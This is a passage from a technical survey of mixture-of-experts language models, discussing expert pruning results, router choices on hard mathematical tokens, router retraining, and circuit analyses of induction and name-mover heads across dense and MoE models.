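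Manzoni used the counts to decide which experts to fine-tune, and tuning the top quarter worked about as well as tuning all of them. The model still ran with all of its experts, including the untuned ones.

Experts outside the top quarter also received 47% of activations in OLMoE, where each token uses eight experts per layer. If the eight choices were independent, all of them would fall within the top quarter for only $0.53^8$, or 0.6%, of tokens. In each layer, almost every token would therefore lose at least one of its experts if only the top quarter were kept.

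A count also doesn't measure how much an expert contributes when it is active. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) ranked the active experts in three models by four statistics, including how often each expert was used. They removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked expert at a single token and compared the effects on loss. None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would increase the loss more, in any of the layers they tested.

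*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes "super experts", which are exceptions to any rule based on frequency. Removing just three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, from 80% to zero. Removing three random experts had no effect. The super experts respond most strongly to the first token of a text, where they produce extremely large values that later attention layers rely on. An expert that is essential at only one token per text could easily look unimportant in a count of activations.

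### Removing experts from ordinary models

Developers have a practical reason to remove experts, since every expert takes up memory even when it is idle. This is called expert pruning. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, pruned DeepSeek-R1 without retraining it. For each domain, they took 25 problems together with R1's own answers and scored every expert by its gate weight times the size of its output. Tokens that the experts changed a lot counted for more. They kept the top 128 or 64 of the 256 experts in each layer and compared this with other ways of choosing:

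| Experts kept per layer | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | USMLE (medical licensing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.9% | 92.7% |
| 128 by importance score | 79.2% | 61.1% | 70.1% | 91.7% |
| 128 most often used | 19.3% | 36.1% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| 128 at random | 8.3% | 21.0% | 35.0% | 57.7% |
| 64 by importance score | 72.8% | 42.5% | 67.5% | 26.6% |

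Half the experts were enough in every column, provided the researchers chose them well. With a quarter of the experts, the mathematics scores held up but the medical exam score fell sharply. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruning damages the ability to write long chains of reasoning. Missing medical knowledge is probably not the reason, because DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model of the same size that is not trained to reason at length, still scored 84.6% on that exam with 64 experts.

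In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) observed this kind of damage directly after cutting Ornith-1.5-122B, a reasoning model with 122 billion parameters, from 256 experts per layer to 64. The pruned model solved 71 of 120 programming problems, compared with 107 for the full model at the same numerical precision. On 44 problems, the pruned model repeated the same text until it reached the length limit, which the full model never did. Pruning a second model, Laguna-S-2.1, reduced the number of problems it solved from 119 to 36 out of 130, even though the pruned model could start again up to twice when it got stuck.

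Removing experts does not always lower scores more on harder tasks. In *RAZOR*, Song and Zheng (2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell only from 76.3% to 75.0%. Its score on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, fell from 62.8% to 49.2%. But *SHAPE* (2026) reports that benchmarks heavy on reasoning tend to be more sensitive, particularly when 40% of the experts are removed. Song and Zheng selected experts using text that included mathematics and code, which may explain the difference.

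How the experts were selected mattered even more than the task. Song and Zheng also pruned half of GLM-4.7-Flash. The complete model scores 31.7% on the same competition. The pruned model scored 30.8% with their method and 0.0% when they kept the most frequently used experts.

Retraining can give much better results. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-235B-A22B kept 97% of its score on a mathematics benchmark with three quarters of its experts removed, but only after the researchers adjusted the weights of the remaining experts. This makes the method useful, but it does not show that the original model had a self-sufficient group of experts for mathematics.

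### Separate modules or spare copies

Song and Zheng's selection method shows why harmless removal is ambiguous. Suppose an expert has gate weight $w$ and output $\mathbf{f}$, and the layer's combined output is $\mathbf{c}$. If the other selected experts take over its weight, removing it changes the layer's output by

$$\frac{w}{1-w} \, \|\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{c}\|$$

Removing an expert with a weight of 0.5 and an output 0.1 away from the combined output changes the combined output by 0.1, once the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Removing one with a weight of 0.01 and an output 9.9 away causes the same change. The effect is small in the first case because the other experts produce nearly the same result, and in the second because the expert, though its output is quite different, has little weight for this token.

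The same ambiguity applies to whole groups of experts. The missing experts may have served other domains, or the remaining ones may duplicate them. Engmann and colleagues found clear signs of such redundancy in OLMoE. Removing seven of a token's eight experts in one layer raised the loss by less than 0.09 on average in the layers they tested from the first to the tenth, but by 0.43 in the last layer.

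There is also a third possibility, a common core of experts that every domain needs. The three explanations predict different results when researchers change which experts they keep:

| Experts kept | Separate modules | Spare copies | Common core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those chosen for the tested domain | Works | Works | Works |
| The same number at random | Fails | Works | Fails |
| The same number chosen for another domain | Fails | Works | Works |

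The usual control removes experts at random to distinguish modules from spare copies. EMO and DeepSeek-R1 both failed with random subsets, so their experts are not simply interchangeable. But a random subset can also fail because it lacks a few experts that every task needs. Su and colleagues counted ten super experts in R1. If pruning could remove any of them independently, a random half would include all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. A subset chosen in the same way for a different domain is a better control because it should include any experts that every task needs.

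The EMO researchers did not report this comparison, but Dong and colleagues did. They also tried the reverse, removing only the experts that ranked in the top 128 for one domain and not for the other two:

| | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.9% |
| Keep 128 chosen for mathematics | 79.2% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Keep 128 chosen for programming | 38.0% | 61.1% | 39.9% |
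| Keep 128 chosen for science | 64.6% | 53.6% | 70.1% |
| Remove mathematics-specific experts | 67.3% | 65.3% | 69.2% |
| Remove programming-specific experts | 78.7% | 55.7% | 71.7% |
| Remove science-specific experts | 79.3% | 61.1% | 59.1% |

R1 did best on each domain with that domain's own experts, and its score fell most when they were removed. This is good causal evidence of specialisation, though only partial specialisation, in a very large model that nobody trained to specialise. With the science experts, R1 still solved most of the mathematics problems, and without its mathematics-specific experts it lost only about ten points, or three of the competition's 30 problems. A single set of 128 experts, chosen for all the domains together, kept over 90% of the full model's average score. The results best fit a large common core with some specialised experts around it.

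"Domain" here also seems to cover more than subject matter. When Dong and colleagues chose experts using mathematical text from pretraining data instead of R1's own solutions, the model scored only 29.3% on AIME 2024. The choice of experts must therefore partly reflect how R1 writes when it reasons.

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested Command A+, an ordinary MoE with 218 billion parameters, against a stricter standard. They chose six groups of 16 experts in advance, one each for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general knowledge. Disabling a group had to hurt performance in its own domain more than disabling 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it hurt performance in any other domain.

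Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Disabling it raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49 and affected the other languages much less. Whether the Spanish and mathematics groups passed depended on the texts, the measure and the statistical rule. For example, disabling the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics problems but also by 11 points on general reasoning questions, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions respectively. Arabic may be a special case because its script identifies it from a single token. Falke and colleagues chose their languages in Case 3 for this property.

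However, Salomone and colleagues may have underestimated the model's modularity. They seem to have defined each group by expert number and disabled the experts with the same 16 numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 30 in the next, so a real pathway would normally include experts with different numbers in different layers. Choosing the 16 experts separately for each layer, as Dong and colleagues did with their larger subsets, would be a fairer test of whether Command A+ has pathways.

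## Case 9: routing on the hard steps of mathematical reasoning

Disabling experts, as in Case 8, can show which ones a model needs, but not whether its router picks the best ones for a given token. In Cases 2 and 3, researchers compared learned routers with an ideal they had fixed in advance, and the routers fell short. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, looked for a similar shortfall in four released language models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, where nobody knows the ideal. When a model was unsure how a correct solution would continue, some other set of experts nearly always did better than the router's choice. The researchers could identify the better set only in hindsight, and when they retrained a router to find such sets, it gained only a small part of the possible improvement.

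### Comparing 33 sets of experts for one token

As in Case 7, the main model is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of its 128 experts per layer for each token. Yoon and colleagues had it solve 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and kept one solution with the right final answer for each. They then did the following for each token, in the model's last layer:

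1. They took the 32 experts with the highest router scores.
2. They added random noise to these scores and selected the eight highest. Repeating this 32 times gave 32 alternative sets of experts.
3. They ran the token through each set, recalculated the gate weights and left the rest of the model unchanged.
4. They recorded the probability that the model then gave to the next token of the solution.

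All the sets are the same size, so extra computation cannot explain why one does better than another, as it might have in Case 4.

The researchers sorted tokens into three groups by the average probability from the 32 alternatives. They called a token confident if this average was above 90%, ambiguous if between 50% and 90%, and fragile if 50% or less. The average excludes the router's own choice, so a token cannot count as fragile merely because the router chose badly.

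| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice is the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Router's choice is in the top 10 | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |

The choice of set hardly matters on confident tokens, because nearly every set gives the right token a probability close to 100%. On fragile tokens, the best set raises that probability from 40.2% to 60.6%. The gap is smaller on ambiguous tokens, but they are twice as common as fragile ones, so they contribute about as much to the total gap.

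On fragile tokens, the router's choice was the best of 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with about 3% expected from a random draw. This does not mean that the router does worse than chance. The 32 alternatives are noisy variations on its choice, and one of them is likely to do better by luck. Even a choice that beat each variation with a probability of 80% would beat 32 independent ones only 0.08% of the time. The router's choice also reached the top 10 on fragile tokens more often than the 30% expected from a random draw.

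Yoon and colleagues also found that the probability with the router's choice closely followed the average over the alternatives, so on fragile tokens the router's choice is about as good as a typical variation on it. They call the router "uninformative" on these tokens, which is too strong. All the alternatives came from the quarter of the experts that the router had scored highest, so the router may still help by ruling out the other 96.

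### Other layers, models and problems

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gap on fragile tokens was 11.4 points in the first layer, 12.8 in a middle layer and 20.4 in the last. The router's choice was best for 4.1%, 2.9% and 0.8% of these tokens in the same three layers. The researchers point out that no later layer can correct a poor choice in the last one. But this also means that any change there, good or bad, affects the prediction directly, which would widen the gap even if the last router were no worse than the others. *C3PO* (2025), which adjusts the mix of experts in OLMoE for each input, also worked best when it changed only the last five of the model's 16 layers.

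These are the results for fragile tokens in the last layer of all four models:

| Model and problems | Share of tokens | Router's choice is best | Router's choice | Best set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME | 10.5% | 0.6% | 37.4% | 56.8% | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, HMMT | 9.2% | 0.7% | 37.5% | 56.5% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPQA | 5.5% | 1.6% | 50.0% | 71.2% | 21.2 |
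| gpt-oss-20b, MATH | 12.8% | 1.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MATH | 11.9% | 0.6% | 42.6% | 67.5% | 24.9 |
| OLMoE, MATH | 14.8% | 6.4% | 57.3% | 78.1% | 20.8 |

Problems from AIME and from HMMT, another mathematics competition, are harder than those in MATH. Their solutions contain more fragile tokens, but the gap on each token is about the same. Harder problems therefore seem to have more points where the choice of experts matters, rather than worse routing at each point. The evidence is thin, with only ten solutions from AIME and ten from HMMT. The model had also solved all of these problems, so the ones too hard for it are missing.

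GPQA has the fewest fragile tokens, although its science questions are also difficult. A fragile token is one that is hard for the model to predict, which is not the same as a hard step in an argument. Case 1 measured difficulty differently, by the time a network needed to learn a task.

The gap appears in all four models and shows no trend with model size. It is largest in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters, and smallest in gpt-oss-20b, which has 21 billion. This is decent evidence that the pattern is common in models of this size, but the largest of the four models is about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek-R1.

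OLMoE is a partial exception. By definition, the alternatives give fragile tokens an average probability of at most 50%, yet the router's choice gave them 57.3%. On ambiguous tokens, the router's choice gave 95.3%, while the alternatives averaged at most 90%. OLMoE's router was therefore clearly better than a random variation. One possible reason is that OLMoE does not rescale its gate weights (see Case 7). Unless the researchers rescaled them, replacing a high-scoring expert with a low-scoring one would also shrink the layer's output, which could make the alternative experts look worse than they are.

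### What training does not tell the router

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of any gradient for unselected experts, which the introduction described. Let $C$ be the loss on the next token. With the select-first formula, the gradient for the score of expert $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} w_j \, \nabla_{\mathbf{y}} C \cdot \left(\mathrm{Expert}_j(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{y}\right) & \text{if expert } j \text{ is selected} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

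In the introduction's example, experts 1 and 2 returned (4, 0) and (0, 2), with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output was (2.92, 0.54). Suppose the loss falls as the first number of the output rises, so that $\nabla_{\mathbf{y}} C = (-1, 0)$. The gradient is $0.73 \times -(4 - 2.92) \approx -0.79$ for expert 1's score and about +0.79 for expert 2's, so training raises the first score and lowers the second. Expert 3 might have returned (10, 0), which would have helped much more, but the layer never ran it, so the gradient for its score is zero.

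A balancing loss does affect expert 3's score, but it depends only on the experts' loads and the router's probabilities. If expert 3 is underused, the loss raises its score by the same amount whether the expert would have returned (10, 0) or (−10, 0). The researchers call this lack of information about unused routes the "counterfactual blind spot".

The formula is correct, but it doesn't fully explain the results. The blind spot affects every token, easy or hard, but the gap is concentrated on fragile tokens, at least partly because confident tokens leave no room for one. The formula for a single token also overstates the blind spot, because all tokens share the same router vectors. Another token with a similar vector may have used expert 3 and raised its score, which raises expert 3's score for the first token too.

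Zhao and colleagues, whose ProbMoE method appeared in Case 4, made much the same diagnosis. They note that ordinary training ignores how a change in scores would change the selection itself. Three methods supply some of the missing information, so they offer a rough test of how much it matters:

- **Sampling sets of experts:** With a fixed number of experts, ProbMoE raised OLMoE's accuracy on grade-school mathematics to 50.2%, compared with 45.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. In Qwen1.5-MoE, accuracy stayed at 53.3%.
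- **Running every expert:** *DenseMixer* runs the unselected experts too during fine-tuning and uses their outputs to estimate a gradient for the router. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, this improved accuracy by about 0.9 points on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME, averaged over three settings for generating text. In one of those settings, the 2024 score fell.
- **Using average outputs:** Panda, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, substitute each unselected expert's average past output during pretraining. They report better results than with standard top-k routing. An average shows what an expert usually returns but not what it would return for this token, so it fills only part of the blind spot.

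The missing information therefore seems to matter in some models, but there is little sign that it limits their performance on hard mathematics. *DenseMixer* improved GPQA scores by 2.3 points on average, more than it improved AIME scores. Repeating the comparison of 33 sets on models trained with these methods would show directly whether the gap on fragile tokens shrinks.

### Choosing with hindsight

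For any single token, the better sets do give the next token of the solution a higher probability. But choosing the best of many sets produces a large gap even if no set is better in general. Suppose the probabilities from different sets follow a normal distribution around 40%, with a standard deviation of ten points. The best of 32 independent draws would then average about 61%, very close to the figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B on fragile tokens. A router has to choose a set before the next token is available, so it could not close most of a gap that arose this way.

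A correct solution can also have more than one good next token. The model may have written "so" where "therefore" would have worked equally well. A set of experts that makes "so" 20 points more likely scores much better in the comparison without reasoning any better. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the model picked a lucky token.

*Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that noise in the routing can change which next tokens a model assigns high probability, even when the text and weights stay the same. A few of the 32 noisy variations will therefore probably favour whichever plausible token the solution contains. A simple control would be to repeat the analysis on wrong solutions. If the best of the 33 sets raised the probability of their tokens by just as much, the gap would be weak evidence about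 good reasoning.

The router also has only weak preferences among many of the experts in these comparisons. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, averaged the router probabilities of Qwen3-30B-A3B by rank. The probability fell by 3.9 percentage points between the first and fifth experts, but by less than 1.5 points between the fifth and the 32nd. "Misrouted" is a strong term for a choice among experts to which the router gives almost equal probabilities. This also matters for studying pathways, because if several of a token's eight experts are selected by tiny margins, an expert's selection is weak evidence that it specialises in that kind of token.

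### Retraining one router

Yoon and colleagues tested whether a router could pick better sets of experts without hindsight by retraining only the last layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this router has about 262,000 weights, less than a thousandth of a percent of the model. They trained each model's router on about 2,200 correct solutions to MATH problems.

The update used only tokens to which the model gave a probability below about 90%. For each one, the researchers sampled alternative sets of experts, 32 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 16 in gpt-oss-20b. If the best alternative $r^+$ had a lower loss than the router's current choice $r^-$, they trained the router to prefer it. Because the two sets are the same size, their training loss simplifies to

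$$\ell = -\Delta \, \log \sigma\left(\beta \left(\sum_{i \in r^+} \delta_i - \sum_{i \in r^-} \delta_i\right)\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in prediction loss between the two sets, $\delta_i$ is how much the score of expert $i$ has changed since the update began, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\beta$ is a constant. If the router chose experts 1 and 2 but experts 1 and 3 would have done better, the terms for expert 1 cancel, so training raises expert 3's score and lowers expert 2's. After the update, the model uses ordinary top-k routing without trying alternative sets.

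The researchers tested the updated models on 60 AIME problems and 30 HMMT problems, with 160 attempts at each. They measured pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts is correct. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a problem succeed, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \bigg/ \binom{n}{K}$$

With eight correct answers in 160 attempts, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 41%.

Pass@K was slightly higher after the update at most values of $K$, in both models and on both competitions. Yoon and colleagues call the differences small and present them as an existence check rather than a way to improve models. Their confidence intervals account for the randomness of the attempts but not for the choice of problems. They also ran the update with only one random seed, so another seed might give a different result.

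The effect on the router's choices was small too. The researchers compared the old and new routers of Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same solutions, apparently from AIME and HMMT. The share of fragile tokens on which the router's choice was best rose from 0.6% to 1.9%, still below the 3% expected from a random draw. The gap on fragile tokens grew from 19.2 to 21.9 points.

When the three groups are weighted by their share of tokens, the average probability of the next token is about 89.6% with the old router, 89.8% with the new one, and 93.6% with the best of the 33 sets. By this rough calculation, the update closed about a twentieth of the gap between the old router's choices and the best sets.

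The updated router chose its experts on unfamiliar problems without seeing the answers, so hindsight cannot explain its better results, as it could in the comparison of 33 sets. If the improvement is real, a linear router can make some better choices without any change to the experts. The result does not show that such a router could close most of the gap.

### Better choices or more varied attempts?

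Pass@K can also rise because a model's attempts become more varied. Chen and colleagues kept the five highest-ranked experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and drew the other three at random from ranks 6 to 32, without any training. With similar settings in three other models, including gpt-oss-20b, pass@64 rose by 4.3 points on average across three benchmarks. The random draws led the models to try a wider variety of solutions, though the experts drawn were presumably no better on average.

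It is unclear whether variety also explains the results of the router update. The updated router makes no random choices, and a slightly larger share of the tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions were confident after the update (75.8%, up from 73.2%), which is evidence against greater variety. Pass@1 would be a better guide to this question than pass@K at large $K$, because varied attempts do not in themselves raise the average success rate.

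The update might also work simply as extra training on the model's own correct solutions. Training the same router on the same solutions with the ordinary prediction loss could rule this out. In *Attention-Aware Routing*, Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on OLMoE, training all its routers and nothing else on about 220,000 examples. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose only from 51.3% to 52.0%.

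They then gave the routers in the last seven layers an additional input: the token's attention to each of the 40 most recent tokens. Accuracy rose to 55.4%. The training loss was the same as before, so the blind spot did not prevent this improvement. Part of the problem may instead be that a linear router cannot extract all the necessary information from the token's vector, although the new routers also had more weights. In the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, a similar change to three layers raised the score on another mathematics test from 78.5% to 79.6%, which is within the variation between training runs. The researchers also used much less training data for that model, so the smaller gain does not show that the benefit declines with model size.

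A router can also get worse if training changes it too freely. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, fine-tuned Moonlight-16B-A3B on 20,000 mathematics examples, updating both the experts and the routers. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 45.8% when a bias pulled the routers towards their pretrained choices, and 29.4% when the routers could change freely. But performance fell sharply when the researchers forced all the tokens of a question or an answer through the experts that the original router had favoured for the whole passage. The pretrained routes seem to be worth preserving in this model, as long as the router can depart from them for individual tokens. Lee and colleagues add that whether such a bias beats free training depends on the model.

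## Case 10: circuits found in small transformers and sought in larger ones

Yoon and colleagues had to judge routers in hindsight because nobody knows how a large MoE ought to route a difficult step in a proof. Researchers can sometimes work out the whole computation in a very small network, then look for it in larger ones. They have done this longest with dense transformers, which have no experts. They usually look for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a particular computation. Circuits from small transformers often reappear in larger ones, though in different components. The best-known circuit also seems to matter less in larger models, at least for learning a task from examples.

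### How an induction head continues a repeated sequence

An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information from the tokens with the highest weights. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a sequence the model has already seen. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later contains "Marie" again:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector. The vector for "Curie" now records that "Marie" came before it.
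2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Marie" gives most of its weight to tokens whose vectors record a preceding "Marie". The only such token is "Curie".
3. The induction head raises the score of "Curie" as the next token.

The induction circuit works for any pair of tokens, even in random sequences. It normally requires at least two layers, because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

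In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period.

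The timing could have another explanation. A model may learn at that point to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other useful mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. A head sets its weight for token $j$ by comparing the current token with a vector called the key, $\mathbf{k}_j$. They mixed each key with the one before it:

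$$\tilde{\mathbf{k}}_j = a\,\mathbf{k}_j + (1-a)\,\mathbf{k}_{j-1}$$

The model learns $a$, which lies between 0 and 1. The new key contains information about the preceding token, so an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. With this key, one-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they did without the key.

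Removing heads from trained models showed that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from the induction heads. The results were less conclusive for small models that also had feed-forward blocks, since attention and feed-forward blocks can produce in-context learning together.

Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They had only about 15 training snapshots of each model, so even the evidence from timing was coarse. But in the largest model they found heads that copied random sequences and also did more abstract work, such as matching words between English, French and German. This shows that induction heads can contribute to in-context learning in a large model, but not how much of it they explain.

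### Removing induction heads from larger models

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran the missing experiment on 12 dense models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt demonstrates. To identify function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on normal prompts for a task, then inserted it into the model as it processed prompts with shuffled answers. A head scored high if this made the right answer more likely.

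Yin and Steinhardt then gave each model ten examples of a task and a new question, and measured its accuracy over 19 tasks. Heads with a high score for one mechanism also tended to score fairly high for the other, so removing one kind could partly remove the other. To separate the two kinds, they removed the strongest induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads hurt much more, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

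This does not refute the original finding, because the two studies measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between early and late tokens as their measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though by less in larger models. Induction heads may also matter during training. They appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, roughly when Trott found previous-token heads emerging, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Nobody has shown that they must start that way, and testing this would take a training run that prevents induction heads from forming.

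Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, extended the search for induction heads to an MoE. The test used 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each ending with the first token of a pair that had appeared earlier. Xu removed every head that gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as an even spread would:

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | With random heads removed instead |
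|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B (dense) | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B (dense) | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE (MoE) | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

A few heads therefore seem essential in all three models, but the models score so low on the test that the results are unreliable. In OLMo 1B, the drop was from 20 correct answers to one. In OLMoE, removing random heads from the same layers caused most of the same drop. Xu's test on ordinary web text is more convincing, because removing the four induction heads from OLMoE reduced accuracy on repeated tokens 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did. So an MoE can depend on induction heads too, although the test doesn't show what its experts do.

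Xu also reports that the share of heads doing identifiable specialised work stays at 17% to 19% in models from 124 million to 410 million parameters. This largely follows from the procedure. Xu examined the top 20.8% of heads in each model and could classify 81% to 93% of them, so the share was bound to be a little under 20.8%. A separate count ranged from 4.7% to 27.3% across the three models in the table.

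### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of their four tasks was to complete sentences like "Mary and John met at the park, and John handed a ball to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model can find it in three steps:

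1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

The researchers scored each step by dividing the effect of disabling the expected heads by the effect of disabling every component that could have contributed. If disabling all those components lowered the model's preference for "Mary" by 4 and disabling only the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 3, that step would score 75%. In the models with at least 160 million parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The smallest model never learned the task.

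The algorithm was more stable than the heads that carried it out. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance hardly changed. Larger models also tended to use more components for the same task, and the correlations between model size and circuit size were 0.6 to 0.9.

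This is good evidence that an algorithm can carry over while its location changes, but it covers only one model family and tasks that a very small model can learn. Tigges and colleagues expect that the pattern may differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms. Their scores measure steps that were already known, so they would not directly reveal a new step in a larger model.

Models of the same size can also use different heads for the same task. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters from six random starts and had it recall a code word from earlier in the text. All six runs learned to do this, but with different heads. In one run, removing four heads from the first layer lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing the heads that another run relied on in its last two layers had no effect.

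Xu concludes that both runs use the same four first-layer heads, because removing them also damaged that other run. Such a match would be a strange coincidence, since the heads in a layer start out interchangeable, like experts. The control for that run removed random heads only from the last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have done the same damage.

### One task, three models, three kinds of head

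In a later study, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu gave the name task to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. All use about a billion parameters per token. Xu selected heads by where they direct their attention, then removed them one kind at a time. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
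| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different kind of head mattered most in each model. The results are noisy, since removing random heads could change accuracy by ten points or more, but the contrast in the first row of changes is too large to be noise.

The result for Pythia seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that name-movers are central in this model family, probably because the two studies chose heads differently. Xu chose heads by attention alone and then removed the whole group, while Tigges and colleagues also required that disabling a head hurt performance. A head can attend to the right name without contributing to the answer. Pythia also seems to have a backup that removing the name-movers alone did not reveal. When Xu removed the name-movers and S-inhibition heads together,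 accuracy fell to 37.6%, and the model on average preferred the wrong name.

The results also depend on the measure used. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE left its accuracy unchanged but cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95, so measuring only accuracy would have hidden the heads' effect.

On the other three tasks, previous-token heads mattered most in OLMoE, and Xu suggests that MoEs in general build their circuits on such heads. That is a reasonable hypothesis to test in other MoEs, but it is based only on OLMoE. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) points out that it is still unclear how far findings about dense models apply to MoEs.

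Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that attention design predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. To reduce performance on repeated sequences by 80%, Venkatesh had to remove 22 heads from Pythia 1.4B and 28 from Pythia 6.9B, but only two to six from each of three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values.

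The counts are not directly comparable, because removing one shared component in Qwen2.5 disrupts six or seven ordinary heads at once. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in their training data. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important component for both the name task and recalling facts was in the first layer. Removing it may simply corrupt the input to every later layer. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after the removal would show whether the damage is specific to these tasks.

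### Multiple-choice questions at 70 billion parameters

The largest model in this line of work is Chinchilla, a dense model with 70 billion parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. It examines how the model finds the letter that matches the answer, not how it knows the answer.

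The researchers could not have studied how a model picks the right letter on multiple-choice questions in the smaller Chinchilla models. The seven-billion-parameter version picked correctly 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, while the large one reached 68%. The smaller model's score rose slightly, to 32%, when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it had some of the knowledge but could not match it to a letter. They suspect the cause is a shortage of multiple-choice questions in the training data rather than the difficulty of the task.

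Their main method was activation patching. They ran the model on one question, replaced a component's output with the output it had produced on a question with a different answer, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. Of about 5,200 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct effect on the model's choice of the correct letter. Patching all 45 at once reproduced most of the model's performance.

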